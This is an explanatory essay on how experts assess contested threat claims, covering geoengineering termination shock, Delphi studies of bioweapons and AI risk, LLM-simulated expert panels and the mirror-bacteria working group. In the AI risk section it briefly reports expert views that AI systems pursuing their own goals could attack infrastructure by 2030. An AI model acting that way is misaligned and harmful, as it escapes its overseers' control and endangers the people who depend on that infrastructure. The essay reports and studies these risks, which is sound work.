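Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, doubted that governments would respond so sensibly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an extra three billion vaccine doses would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of at most $120 billion, yet production remained far too low. They also pointed out that a severe solar storm could damage aircraft, satellites and power grids at the same time. Spare aircraft are much less reassuring if the same event could ground them along with the main fleet. Nuclear war could also ground both, and governments would then have more urgent problems than restarting the flights.

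All three papers agree that only a global calamity could stop a well-run programme with capable partners in many countries. Baum and colleagues thought even the world wars would not have been large enough, and Parker and Irvine accepted that a global nuclear war might be. Tang and Kemp considered the risks of a small, well-coordinated programme negligible. But they thought governments would be most likely to use the technique in a world of extreme warming and divided politics, where governments would mask more warming and cooperate less.

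The main disagreement is over whether people would build the robust system that Parker and Irvine describe. Parker and Irvine thought it would be "absurdly reckless" not to, but they also mentioned New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear plant, where people had taken too few precautions. Parker (2018) wrote on a mailing list that the system would still be vulnerable if people chose not to make it resilient, so his conclusion is conditional. Suppose that the chance of a shock is 1 in 1,000 with a robust system and 1 in 10 with a fragile one, and that there is an 80% chance of getting the robust one. The overall chance is (0.8 × 0.001) + (0.2 × 0.1), or about 2%. Nearly all of it comes from the fragile system, so critics could be right to worry even if Parker and Irvine are right about the robust one.

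They also differ about how much weight to give a global catastrophe, and the available estimates do little to settle the question. Tang and Kemp cite a model that put the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% per year, or about 60% over a century if it stayed constant. The estimates they cite for a severe solar storm range from 0.46% to 20.3% over about a decade, or roughly 5% to 90% over a century. Not every such event would end the flights, and nobody in this exchange estimated how many would. Parker and Irvine called a shock "much less likely" than earlier work had assumed without giving a probability, while Tang and Kemp deliberately asked what was plausible instead of what was probable.

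### What the panels were asked

Large panels in the United States, the European Union and Britain have since assessed solar geoengineering. The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) is a peer-reviewed report that gives its committee's consensus. In Europe, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Scoping paper* (2023) set out a request from the European Commission, and SAPEA, a consortium of academies, reviewed the evidence in *Solar radiation modification* (2024). The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published its own *Solar radiation modification* (2025).

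| Panel | Members | Question | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | 16, including climate scientists, lawyers and a philosopher | What research to do, and how to govern it | Spend $100–200 million on research over five years |
| SAPEA, for the Commission's advisers | 20, from natural science, economics, law, politics and philosophy | How to handle the risks and opportunities of research and use | Keep cutting emissions, with a moratorium on use |
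| Royal Society | 11, all natural scientists | What climate science shows about the effects and risks | Use it, if at all, only to supplement emissions cuts |

None of these questions called for the probability of a termination shock. The Royal Society came closest to assessing the claim, but dealt mainly with the physics. It found that at least half of the masked warming would return in the first decade after termination, and that a break of a few months to a year should not cause strong effects. It expressed "high confidence" that the technique could mask global warming, and judged that an abrupt end to a large programme would "very likely" have strong impacts on natural ecosystems. Neither judgment is an estimate of how likely the flights are to stop.

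Irvine was one of the panel's 11 members, so the Royal Society's agreement with his paper about the months-long grace period is not fully independent evidence. The other ten members and eight outside reviewers did have a chance to object. The panel listed his funding from organisations that support work on the subject. People who know the subject well and have no stake in it are hard to find, as they were for the collider panels.

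The European working group included many more of the relevant disciplines, and its two chairs were frank about its disagreements. Members disagreed about how much anyone can know about the risks, whether climate models capture the conditions in which governments would use the technique, and whether anyone could govern it fairly for generations. Some "perform the very research others consider should be prohibited". The chairs also warned that specialists in this field are self-selected, since they tend to worry about climate change and to think geoengineering is worth studying.

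The Commission's advisers were pessimistic about the political links. Some forms of the technique would need a strong system of global governance for generations, and they wrote in the opinion hosted as ProClim's *Solar radiation modification* that it was "not clear how one could be created". SRM360, an information site where Irvine is editorial director, reports in *The European Commission Receives Recommendations on SRM* that the advisers also saw possible valuable benefits from the technique if warming overshot its targets. A working paper from the UN Environment Programme, which de Richter (2026) quoted on a mailing list, is more negative and concludes that current science does not support the technique as a viable response to climate change. The Royal Society's confidence that the haze would cool the planet is compatible with both judgments, because a viable policy requires more than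 cooling.

### What surveys of experts measure

In *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts*, Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019) surveyed 723 negotiators and scientists involved in international climate policy. Those who expected severe global damage from climate change were more opposed to geoengineering than those who expected less, but those who expected severe damage in their own country were more supportive.

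The survey can't show why. People who think natural systems are fragile may reasonably fear both global warming and further interference with the climate. People who distrust governments may expect them to fail both at cutting emissions and at managing a haze. Those who expect their own country to suffer may be more willing to accept a risk that the whole world would share. Some respondents may instead have decided what they think of geoengineering first and adjusted their other answers to fit.

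Expected climate damage is relevant to the decision about whether to use the technique, as Baum and colleagues' rule shows, but it has much less bearing on whether spare aircraft would survive a solar storm. A survey that asks for overall support combines the two questions, so an analyst can't treat 723 answers as 723 assessments of the threat. The result also depends on who takes part. A panel with more people who fear severe global damage would probably be more hostile to geoengineering, even if everyone on it agreed about termination shock. Asking about each link separately would at least show where participants disagree.

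In a later survey, for the Royal Society's briefing, researchers did ask separate questions. They contacted 50 experts in March 2025 and collated 22 replies. The experts scored several techniques from 1 to 6 on how effectively they could cool the planet by 1 °C, how high the technical barriers were and how well scientists understood each technique. They also scored the risks, but the Royal Society left those scores out after peer reviewers raised concerns about how to interpret them. The concerns were reasonable, because one expert could use a 5 to mean probable moderate harm and another could use it to mean a tiny chance of disaster.

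The organisers had mainly approached people who had contributed to climate modelling, scientific assessments or a workshop on brightening clouds. They can judge the cooling, but aviation engineers and conflict researchers would know more about what might stop the flights. A structured elicitation could ask the engineers how many months it would take to restore the flights if an attack destroyed half the fleet, with a range for each answer. Past shutdowns of airports and power grids could provide seed questions, whose known answers could be used to weight the experts by performance, but there is no comparable record of governments restarting a planetary cooling system after a nuclear war.

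### One team to build it and another to break it

The physicist David Keith and colleagues have proposed dividing geoengineering research between two teams. One would develop the best intervention it could, and the other would look for every way that intervention might fail. Calogero had suggested something similar for particle colliders, but colliders already have detailed designs. For geoengineering, the first team's most useful contribution might be to write such a design.

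The dispute over termination shock shows why the design should be fixed before opposed teams debate it. Parker and Irvine defended a system with spare aircraft and many airfields, but did not specify how many of each or whether the electronics could withstand a solar storm. Tang and Kemp could therefore attack the system for its fragile electronics, and its defenders could answer that a sensible designer would protect them. If the design were fixed, the team attacking it could work out which aircraft would still fly after a storm and how long replacements would take. That team could also challenge the assumption that several countries would pay to keep spare fleets idle for decades.

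There is little sign that anyone has carried out the proposal. Erbach's overview of current research includes climate modelling, laboratory work and governance studies but no pair of teams with these assignments, though a short overview could have missed one. Erbach also notes that most research has concerned likely climate effects, not the engineering needed for deployment, which leaves an opposing team with little design to attack.

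The largest British programme also appears to have no team whose job is to try to defeat a particular design; Erbach does not describe one. Its funder, the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), announced £56.8 million in May 2025 for 21 projects on whether cooling the climate could ever be feasible, scalable, safe and governable. These aims leave room for finding failures, and the programme has an independent oversight committee, but overseeing projects is a different job from trying to defeat a design.

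The closest thing to a development team may be Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-US startup that has raised $75 million to develop a complete system, including its own particles, a means of delivery and atmospheric monitoring. In April 2026 it published proposals for safety and control. A serious opposing team would need access to the company's proprietary details and permission to publish whatever it found.

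Some opponents would object to the whole exercise, including the team looking for failures. SAPEA describes the worry that research builds momentum towards deployment, and that the prospect of a technical remedy weakens efforts to cut emissions. Even critical research might have these effects, because each fault the second team finds helps the first improve its design. In 2024, civil society groups, including Indigenous and climate justice organisations, warned that even the cautious advice to the European Commission risked legitimising solar geoengineering, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Civil society groups decry recommendations to EU on Solar Radiation Modification*.

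SAPEA also notes that research can make people more reluctant to use a technique or show that it would not work. Research can be stopped, as when organisers cancelled planned outdoor experiments in Sweden and California. But they did so because of public opposition and wider concerns about interfering with the climate, not because anyone had found a fault, so the cancellations don't show that critical findings would have the same effect. The National Academies recommended that research have "exit ramps", conditions under which it would end. If the second team's findings could meet one of those conditions, its work would be harder to dismiss as quality control for the first team.

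## Bioweapons and AI risks: what Delphi rounds do to disagreement

Unlike a survey, a Delphi study lets experts hear from one another between rounds, and their answers usually move closer together. Researchers have argued for half a century about whether the answers also become more accurate.

### Seven experts and a bombing campaign

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described one of its first trials in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), which secrecy had kept out of print for about a decade. Seven experts imagined themselves as Soviet planners and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions production by a set amount. Even this early question belonged to no single discipline, since the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems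 analyst and an electronics engineer.

The experts filled in five questionnaires, roughly one a week, and the organisers interviewed them after the first and third. Between rounds, the organisers shared the factors other members had considered and some of the data members had requested. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last, so the ratio of highest to lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

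Nobody has ever been able to check which expert was right, so the trial showed that the rounds could produce agreement, but not that the agreed answer was accurate. Dalkey and Helmer also conceded that they had led the experts to some extent by choosing what information to pass on.

### Agreement and accuracy

The same narrowing can happen for good or bad reasons. The answers below are invented, for a panel of five and a question whose true answer is 100.

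| | Answers | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20, 40, 60, 95, 105 | 60 | 85 |
| Second round, if the poorly informed move | 80, 85, 90, 95, 105 | 90 | 25 |
| Second round, if the well informed move | 45, 50, 60, 65, 70 | 60 | 25 |

The range of estimates can narrow between rounds because the three people who were furthest off read the others' reasons and find them convincing, which improves the median. It can also narrow because the two who were nearly right give way to the majority. The median then stays where it was, and the panel loses its best information. Anyone who saw only the range would think both outcomes equally good.

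In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique that RAND itself published, Harold Sackman argued that the method often produces artificial consensus. Organisers often ask only the people with unusual answers to justify themselves, and the easiest way to avoid having to do so is to move towards the middle. Sackman also thought that anonymity lets experts answer carelessly, since nobody will hold them to what they said. He wanted organisations to stop using conventional Delphi until it had been shown to be scientifically sound.

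Gene Rowe and George Wright later reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about the same in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about the same in two. But in many of these experiments, the participants were students instead of experts, the questions had answers anyone could look up, and the feedback was the group's average without reasons.

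This record doesn't refute Sackman. If the majority is usually nearer the truth, people who conform to it will usually improve their answers, whether or not they have learned anything. The majority may usually be nearer the truth on almanac questions, but there is much less reason to expect this for a threat claim that hardly anyone on the panel has studied.

Organisers can at least keep the first-round answers, the only ones the experts gave independently. It also helps to check whether experts who changed their answers gave a new reason.

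### The bioweapons study

Crystal Boddie and colleagues assessed the threat from biological weapons in a modified Delphi study, published in Science in 2015. They relied on expert opinion because there have been few attacks and intelligence is limited, as Boddie explained in *Assessing the Biological Threat* (2015), a presentation at a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva. The US Department of Homeland Security supported the work.

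The 59 participants were all American experts, from fields that included biological science, public health, veterinary medicine, nonproliferation and counterterrorism. They answered two anonymous rounds of questions, and the main finding was that they disagreed about the threat. Their estimates of the probability of a large-scale biological attack within the next ten years covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%. Their estimates of the probability that intelligence agencies would give usable warning of an attack ranged from about 5% to 75%.

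The experts agreed on some comparisons. They thought use by a state was significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other non-state groups, especially if the state acted openly. They rated religious extremists the most likely attackers, but not by enough to separate them reliably from other violent groups. Judging which of two dangers is greater is probably easier than judging how great either is. The comparison may be enough for a policymaker deciding where to direct attention, but someone deciding how much to spend also needs the probability.

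Boddie and colleagues also asked about threat characterisation, which is laboratory research on biological dangers for the purpose of defence. *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, which also used a modified Delphi study, explains that this work can improve risk assessments, but that something might escape from the laboratory or somebody might misuse the results. Of the 59 experts, 51 said there was a "red line" that such research should not cross, but few of them said where it was, so the apparent consensus had little substance.

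The wide spread of probabilities is harder to interpret, because the question covered a chain of events. Somebody has to want to carry out a large attack, be capable of it and avoid being stopped. A counterterrorism analyst knows most about the first and a biologist about the second. If both think there is a 50% chance that a capable-looking group will try, but the biologist gives it a 10% chance of succeeding and the analyst gives it 90%, their overall answers are 5% and 45%. They agree about intentions and disagree about biology, but nobody could tell this from the overall answers alone. If the analyst knew where they disagreed, they could reasonably defer to the biologist.

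Organisers can check whether disagreement follows professional lines by reporting answers by profession, without identifying anyone. If the biologists' answers cluster at the bottom of the scale and the security specialists' at the top, the next step is to ask both groups about the links in the threat mechanism where their knowledge differs. If each profession is as divided as the whole panel, something other than profession probably explains the disagreement.

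A more recent Delphi study, *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, left out specialists in the converging technologies that its panel discussed, because its focus was on biosecurity. The organisers recruited experts in biosafety and biosecurity from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, partly through referrals from other participants. They set demanding criteria for qualifications, publications and reputation, but a strong reputation in biosafety doesn't make up for missing expertise when the answer depends on what the other technologies can do.

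### What an average is worth

If half of a panel's members put the chance of an attack at 10% and the other half put it at 90%, the mean is 50%, a figure no member believes.

There is still a good argument for using it. Whether or not the attack happens, half the members will have a Brier score of 0.01 and the other half 0.81, for an average of 0.41. The mean scores 0.25, which is better. In general,

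score of the mean = average score of the members − variance of their probabilities

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.4² = 0.16. Since a variance can't be negative, the mean never does worse than the average member, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. But 0.25 is also the score of someone who answers 50% to every question. Averaging has protected the analyst from picking the wrong half of the panel, without providing any information about the attack.

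The mean also depends on whom the organisers invited. If two thirds of the members had come from the camp that says 10%, the mean would have been 37%, even though nobody would have learned anything new about biological weapons. Readers can notice this only if they see the full set of answers rather than just the mean.

The ten-year period that the 2015 panel considered has ended with no publicly known attack that fits the description. This counts heavily against the highest answers. Someone who began with equal confidence in forecasts of 90% and 10% should now favour the lower one by 9 to 1, because this outcome had a 90% chance under the lower forecast and only a 10% chance under the higher one. The outcome does little to separate the lower answers. Between 30% and 10%, the odds move only to about 1.3 to 1 in favour of 10%.

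### 272 experts on 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a much larger Delphi study. Alexander Saeri and colleagues ran its three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and asked about 24 risks ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm by how likely they thought each was in the following five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

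The table shows the average probability of a catastrophe for the five risks the experts rated most severe. "Business as usual" assumes no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
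| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. Even with the mitigations, none fell below 5%.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks are related, so it can't be calculated from these separate estimates alone. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the catastrophes coincided as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%, the largest single estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that nobody asked about the combined probability and that the risks are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon would belong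 under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The averages also depend on the definition of a catastrophe. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but people who tested the questionnaire pointed out that this was too low, and some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year. Raising it to $100 billion left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is neither "severe" nor "catastrophic". Two experts who both answered 20% for weapons and cyberattacks may also have had different events in mind, one a wave of cybercrime and the other an epidemic.

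### Who took part, and what they were asked

The organisers invited 826 people from a database of researchers and conference attendees or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Around a hundred more apparently came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may well be more worried than their colleagues. Participants then rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may have skewed the ratings further towards worry.

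To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria are sensible for a study of AI policy, but they would exclude a microbiologist who had never worked on AI, and they did not require any knowledge of microbiology from people judging a category that includes biological weapons.

None of the questions concerned a physical mechanism. The weapons category runs from malware to nuclear explosives, and the 84 AI risk specialists gave one set of probabilities for all of it. The category's 21% is therefore not evidence for or against any particular threat claim in biology, chemistry or materials science.

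The paper also does not report how far the answers moved between rounds, though the organisers have published the data. The later questionnaires contained each expert's previous answers. This saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged, so a lack of movement would be weak evidence of firm conviction. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. If most of them held unusual views, the remaining answers would have moved closer together even if nobody had changed their mind.

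The organisers did define consensus for a separate set of questions, about how vulnerable various groups and industries are to each risk. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to fall exactly on it (the supplement says 50%). For groups such as AI users and developers, consensus was reached in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". This is partly because the scale ends at 5. When the median is 5, at least half the experts must have answered 5, which nearly meets the 60% requirement. A median of 3 can come from a panel split evenly between 2, 3 and 4.

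The organisers set no consensus threshold for the probabilities of harm and reported that the experts differed most about catastrophes. The written comments give some idea why. Some experts expected that by 2030 AI systems pursuing their own goals could sustain sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. Others replied that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from human values in the model. A 30% estimate from the first group and a 1% estimate from the second reflect different views of what an AI system is, and averaging them won't resolve that disagreement.

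Another exchange showed that the question was ambiguous. After reading earlier comments on AI systems that work less well for some groups of people, one expert asked whether "harm" meant all the harm or only the amount beyond what would happen without AI. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function. It has been less accurate for some patients, who may miss out on transplants as a result, but the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get. Two people who agreed on all these facts could still give very different answers, depending on how they read "harm". Further rounds can legitimately remove this kind of disagreement, provided the organisers rewrite the question.

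### Asking for a range, then talking

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Anca Hanea and colleagues described in a 2017 paper, combines Delphi's private answers with open discussion. Experts first investigate the question and write down their own estimates. They then see the group's anonymous answers and discuss the differences with the help of a facilitator. Each expert then makes a second private estimate. The organisers usually take a plain average of these, though they can weight experts by performance if they have seed questions. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and the experts don't have to agree.

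Under the protocol, each expert estimates a quantity by giving, in order, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value.

Asking for the extremes first makes experts think about reasons for low and high values before they settle on a best estimate. Asking for their confidence separately avoids a common problem, since people asked for an 80% range tend to give one much too narrow to contain the true value 80% of the time.

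Since experts choose different levels of confidence, the organisers stretch or shrink the ranges to a common one. To convert a range to 80%, they multiply its distance from the best guess on each side by 80 and divide by the stated confidence. An expert who answers 10, 40, 20 and 50% becomes

- lower end: 20 − (20 − 10) × 80/50 = 4
- upper end: 20 + (40 − 20) × 80/50 = 52

A colleague who gave the same three values with 80% confidence keeps the range of 10 to 40. The conversion is crude because it assumes that uncertainty grows linearly, and because it can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of attacks, which the organisers then have to cut off at zero.

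### Splitting a scenario into small estimates

A question such as "How much damage will AI-assisted cybercrime do?" combines several causal steps into one estimate, as does the question about a large biological attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, instead breaks nine scenarios into smaller estimates. Each model covers the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm each success does. Experts receive estimates of these figures for the period before language models became available, and judge how increasingly capable AI systems would change them. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each factor's range and combines the values to produce a range for the total.

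In a simplified version with invented numbers of attacks, 100 criminals each make 20 attempts and 5% of the attempts succeed, so there are 100 victims. If 30% of the victims pay a ransom and the average payment is $550,000, the criminals collect $16.5 million. An expert on criminal groups can check the number of criminals, and a specialist in network defence can check the success rate. If two experts disagree about the total, they can see which numbers they disagree on.

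Splitting a threat into factors requires many questions, and small errors compound. If experts overestimate the effect of AI on each of four factors by 50%, multiplying the factors makes the total about five times too high. Averaging more experts helps only if their errors differ, and a panel that shares an exaggerated view of AI will overestimate every factor.

A single ambiguous question can do similar damage. The 30% and the $550,000 in the example come from the briefing for one of these models, which asked for the average amount that victims pay if they pay. When Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz put the same questions to panels of language models for *Scalable Delphi*, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. A risk model that then multiplied this figure by the payment rate would count that rate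 twice. In the simplified example, the total would fall from $16.5 million to about $5 million, and the result would not look wrong. The researchers found the error by reading the panels' reasoning, and most of the discrepancy disappeared when they reworded the question.

### Panels of simulated experts

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and its experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A language model can simulate the whole panel in a few minutes. In *Scalable Delphi*, five copies of a model receive the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware engineer or a compliance officer. They give estimates and reasons, another copy summarises these without names, and the five revise their answers.

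Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on questions with known answers. One benchmark gave the success rates of ten AI agents on three kinds of cybersecurity task. They hid one of the 30 figures, showed the panel the rest, and asked it to estimate the missing one, then repeated this for the other figures. Across three benchmarks and the two models from the ice-sheet rerun, the correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that the estimates rise in a perfectly straight line with the true values.

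On the benchmark with 30 figures, much of this came from the numbers alone. When the researchers removed all names and descriptions, the correlation was still about 0.82, and averaging the other agents' scores on the same kind of task gave 0.79. On another benchmark, which had a single column of scores, panels that weren't told which agents they were judging did no better than chance, while panels that were told did very well. So the models were using the evidence, but the most useful evidence was which AI system had produced a score.

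Estimates can correlate highly with the true values and still be wrong. If the true values are 10, 20 and 30% and a panel estimates 40, 50 and 60%, the correlation is 1, but every estimate is 30 percentage points too high. In these tests, though, most of the panels' estimates were close to the true values.

The larger problem is that the benchmark questions are unlike the ones analysts need a panel to answer. A missing score is easier to estimate when 29 similar scores are provided. Analysts have no comparable data on how many criminals took up earlier generations of a tool that doesn't exist yet, or how often a novel material behaved as its inventor predicted. Seed questions have the same weakness. *Scalable Delphi* treats the benchmarks as a test that a reliable method must pass, but not as final proof of reliability.

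Comparing simulated panels with human ones doesn't fill the gap. In an earlier study, two panels of human experts estimated the effect of AI on a cyberattack scenario, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. One model's answers differed from the first panel's by only 5.0 points, so they must have differed from the second panel's by at least 11.6 points, and nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. The models' answers also stayed close to those of human experts when a question was near a known starting point, but diverged on longer extrapolations, where analysts most need help.

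On the ransomware questions, the Delphi rounds removed most of the disagreement within each panel of simulated experts but little of the larger disagreement between models. Two different characters played by the same model initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and by 0.5 points after seeing the group's answers. The same character played by two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Anyone who ran one panel and used its final spread to measure uncertainty would have been far too confident, and this is a risk in Delphi studies generally. *Scalable Delphi* recommends looking at the first-round spread and at the differences between models instead.

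The human experts converged less than one of the model panels. On the same questions, a measure of spread fell by about a quarter in the human panel, from 0.73 to 0.55, and by about three fifths in that model's panel, from 0.49 to 0.19. The other model's panel had little room to converge because its spread started at 0.10.

The invented professions also made little difference. When the researchers replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters, the average estimates changed by 3.0 points for one model and 1.9 for the other. A simulated panel of an impact physicist, a climatologist and a crop scientist may therefore be closer to one well-read generalist answering three times. Such a panel could still help find ambiguous questions before the real specialists see them, as the ransom question shows, but it does not supply the independent knowledge of separate fields that a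 cross-disciplinary threat claim requires.

Models have also done poorly at recognising which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With so few pairs, random guessing would reach 60% about one time in thirty. The researchers estimated that a human would agree with the experts 77% of the time, so the experts' verdicts are open to dispute. In November 2026 Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it. Weighing reasons in a Delphi round is a different task, but it also requires telling a good argument from one that merely sounds good. A simulated expert that can't do this has little to go on in the second round except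 the majority view.

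## How scientists came to warn against mirror bacteria

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria first had to put the threat claim together from several fields, and then tried to refute it. A Delphi panel, by contrast, usually judges questions the organisers have already written.

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one. Mirror bacteria would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made any, and the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the ability to do so is probably at least a decade away. Immune systems and natural predators evolved to deal with ordinary bacteria and might fail to recognise mirror ones. If so, mirror bacteria could cause life-threatening infections in people, animals and plants, and spread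 like an invasive species. WHO is much less worried about individual mirror-image molecules, which chemists already make and which may be useful as drugs.

Chemists and synthetic biologists, who build or redesign living systems, can judge whether anyone could make a mirror bacterium. Microbiologists would know most about whether it would grow outside a laboratory, immunologists about whether a body would detect it, and ecologists about whether predators would keep it in check.

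### Warnings that nobody followed up

In 1992 James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, two chemists at Purdue University, wrote a letter to *Science* in response to a paper about a mirror-image protein. They predicted that escaped mirror life would have "a built-in immunity to attack" from normal life (quoted in McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). They advised anyone hoping to create life to consider this "in detail before getting started", and to expect trouble from the public, politicians and their own peers.

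The two chemists were trespassing, in Ballantyne's sense, because immunity and predators were outside their field. They asked for a detailed study, but nobody did one. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) quotes a 2010 Wired article that raised the danger again and added that researchers "would have to keep an eye on that". Specialists had some excuse for ignoring these remarks. David Relman, a microbiologist and infectious-disease specialist at Stanford, told the science writer Stephen Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that the argument had been almost purely theoretical 20 years earlier.

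In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia looking for bold ideas that the US National Science Foundation might fund. Mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute. But no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended. Glass thought he came closest, because he works with disease-causing microbes, but he doesn't study how they infect their hosts. By Goldman's test for endorsements, the group's enthusiasm was poor evidence that the idea was safe.

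The foundation then funded a team to work towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she writes that she worked on one part of the problem and "was not equipped to consider the ecological or human health implications".

### From a funder's question to a panel

The request for a risk assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a funder interested in catastrophic risks that became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Around 2016, its staff began compiling files on the worst biological risks, and one staff member suggested looking into mirror life. Ornes reports that in 2019 the organisation started funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life. Open Philanthropy describes a later grant of $1 million only as supporting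 work on "topics related to biosecurity". Esvelt had pioneered the gene drive, a technique for spreading an engineered trait through a wild population, and had then urged caution about using it.

The New York Times (2024) gives a different order of events, in which Esvelt vaguely wondered about the risk himself and later took his concerns to the funder. Both accounts may be true, since the discussions went on for years. In either case, the funder was looking for possible biological catastrophes before anyone had assessed this one.

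Esvelt grew more worried as he read about microbes, their predators and immunity. He knew he wasn't an expert in all of these subjects, so he started calling people who were. In February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he laid out the argument to Relman, hoping to hear what he had missed, but Relman couldn't tell him. Back in California, Relman put the argument to ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew well, hoping one of them would see a flaw, but none did. "Something about it was new to every person," he said. One would expect that of a claim that no discipline owns, but it also means he was collecting first reactions from people who had never studied the problem.

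Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at the University of Chicago, and others including Adamala, to see whether they could make the case that mirror life would not wipe out humanity. In late 2023 and early 2024 this became an organised investigation, in which experts were asked to falsify the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat if anyone built them. James Smith joined in mid-2024 and now directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports work on the issue. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that members had to answer questions such as "Where is there a hole in this?"

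This assignment made the group a red-team panel, but without the separate opposing team that Calogero had wanted for colliders. Esvelt and Relman, who had developed the mirror-life claim, also belonged to the group that was supposed to refute it. Nobody outside the group was assigned to judge whether the group had tried hard enough.

No neutral body chose the members either. Relman began with people he knew. Open Philanthropy brought researchers who were working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. Early in 2024 Relman visited Glass with James Wagstaff, a structural biologist on Open Philanthropy's staff. Glass's first thought was "This can't be real", but as they went through the arguments and counterarguments he started to feel ill. He and Szostak went on to chair the formal working group, which began to form in mid-2024. Smith helped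 them recruit more members and write the paper at the same time, so the later recruits joined when the conclusion was already taking shape. Their signatures show that they found the case persuasive, but are weaker evidence that they had tried hard to refute it.

### How the specialists changed their minds

Many members began with a plausible objection. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, knew that the immune system can make antibodies against any shape, and thought, "Who cares if it's a mirror?" When he looked more closely, he realised that the body might never detect the bacteria, and so might not start making the antibodies. Scientific American's *Deadly 'reverse' cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* is by an evolutionary biologist who expected the cells to be fragile and to find nothing to eat. Many of the other authors also doubted that mirror bacteria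 could survive outside a laboratory, as Glass explained in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, but they concluded that there would be enough food.

An analyst who phoned ten immunologists in 2022 might have heard ten confident answers about antibodies. If Hand's second thoughts are right, all ten would have made the same mistake, and their agreement would have looked like strong evidence. Smith says his immunologist colleagues typically started by defending the immune system and took longer to consider how its parts depend on one another.

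The panel's members spent weeks reading the scientific literature and discussing the arguments on video calls. Chemists and biologists, who had known little about one another's progress, caught up on it and learned from immunologists how living things defend themselves. Relman says that the threat became clear as they combined this knowledge. But some of the people leading the discussion were already worried. Hand had abandoned a first impression after a closer look, and might have changed views again if someone who doubted the danger had led a still closer one.

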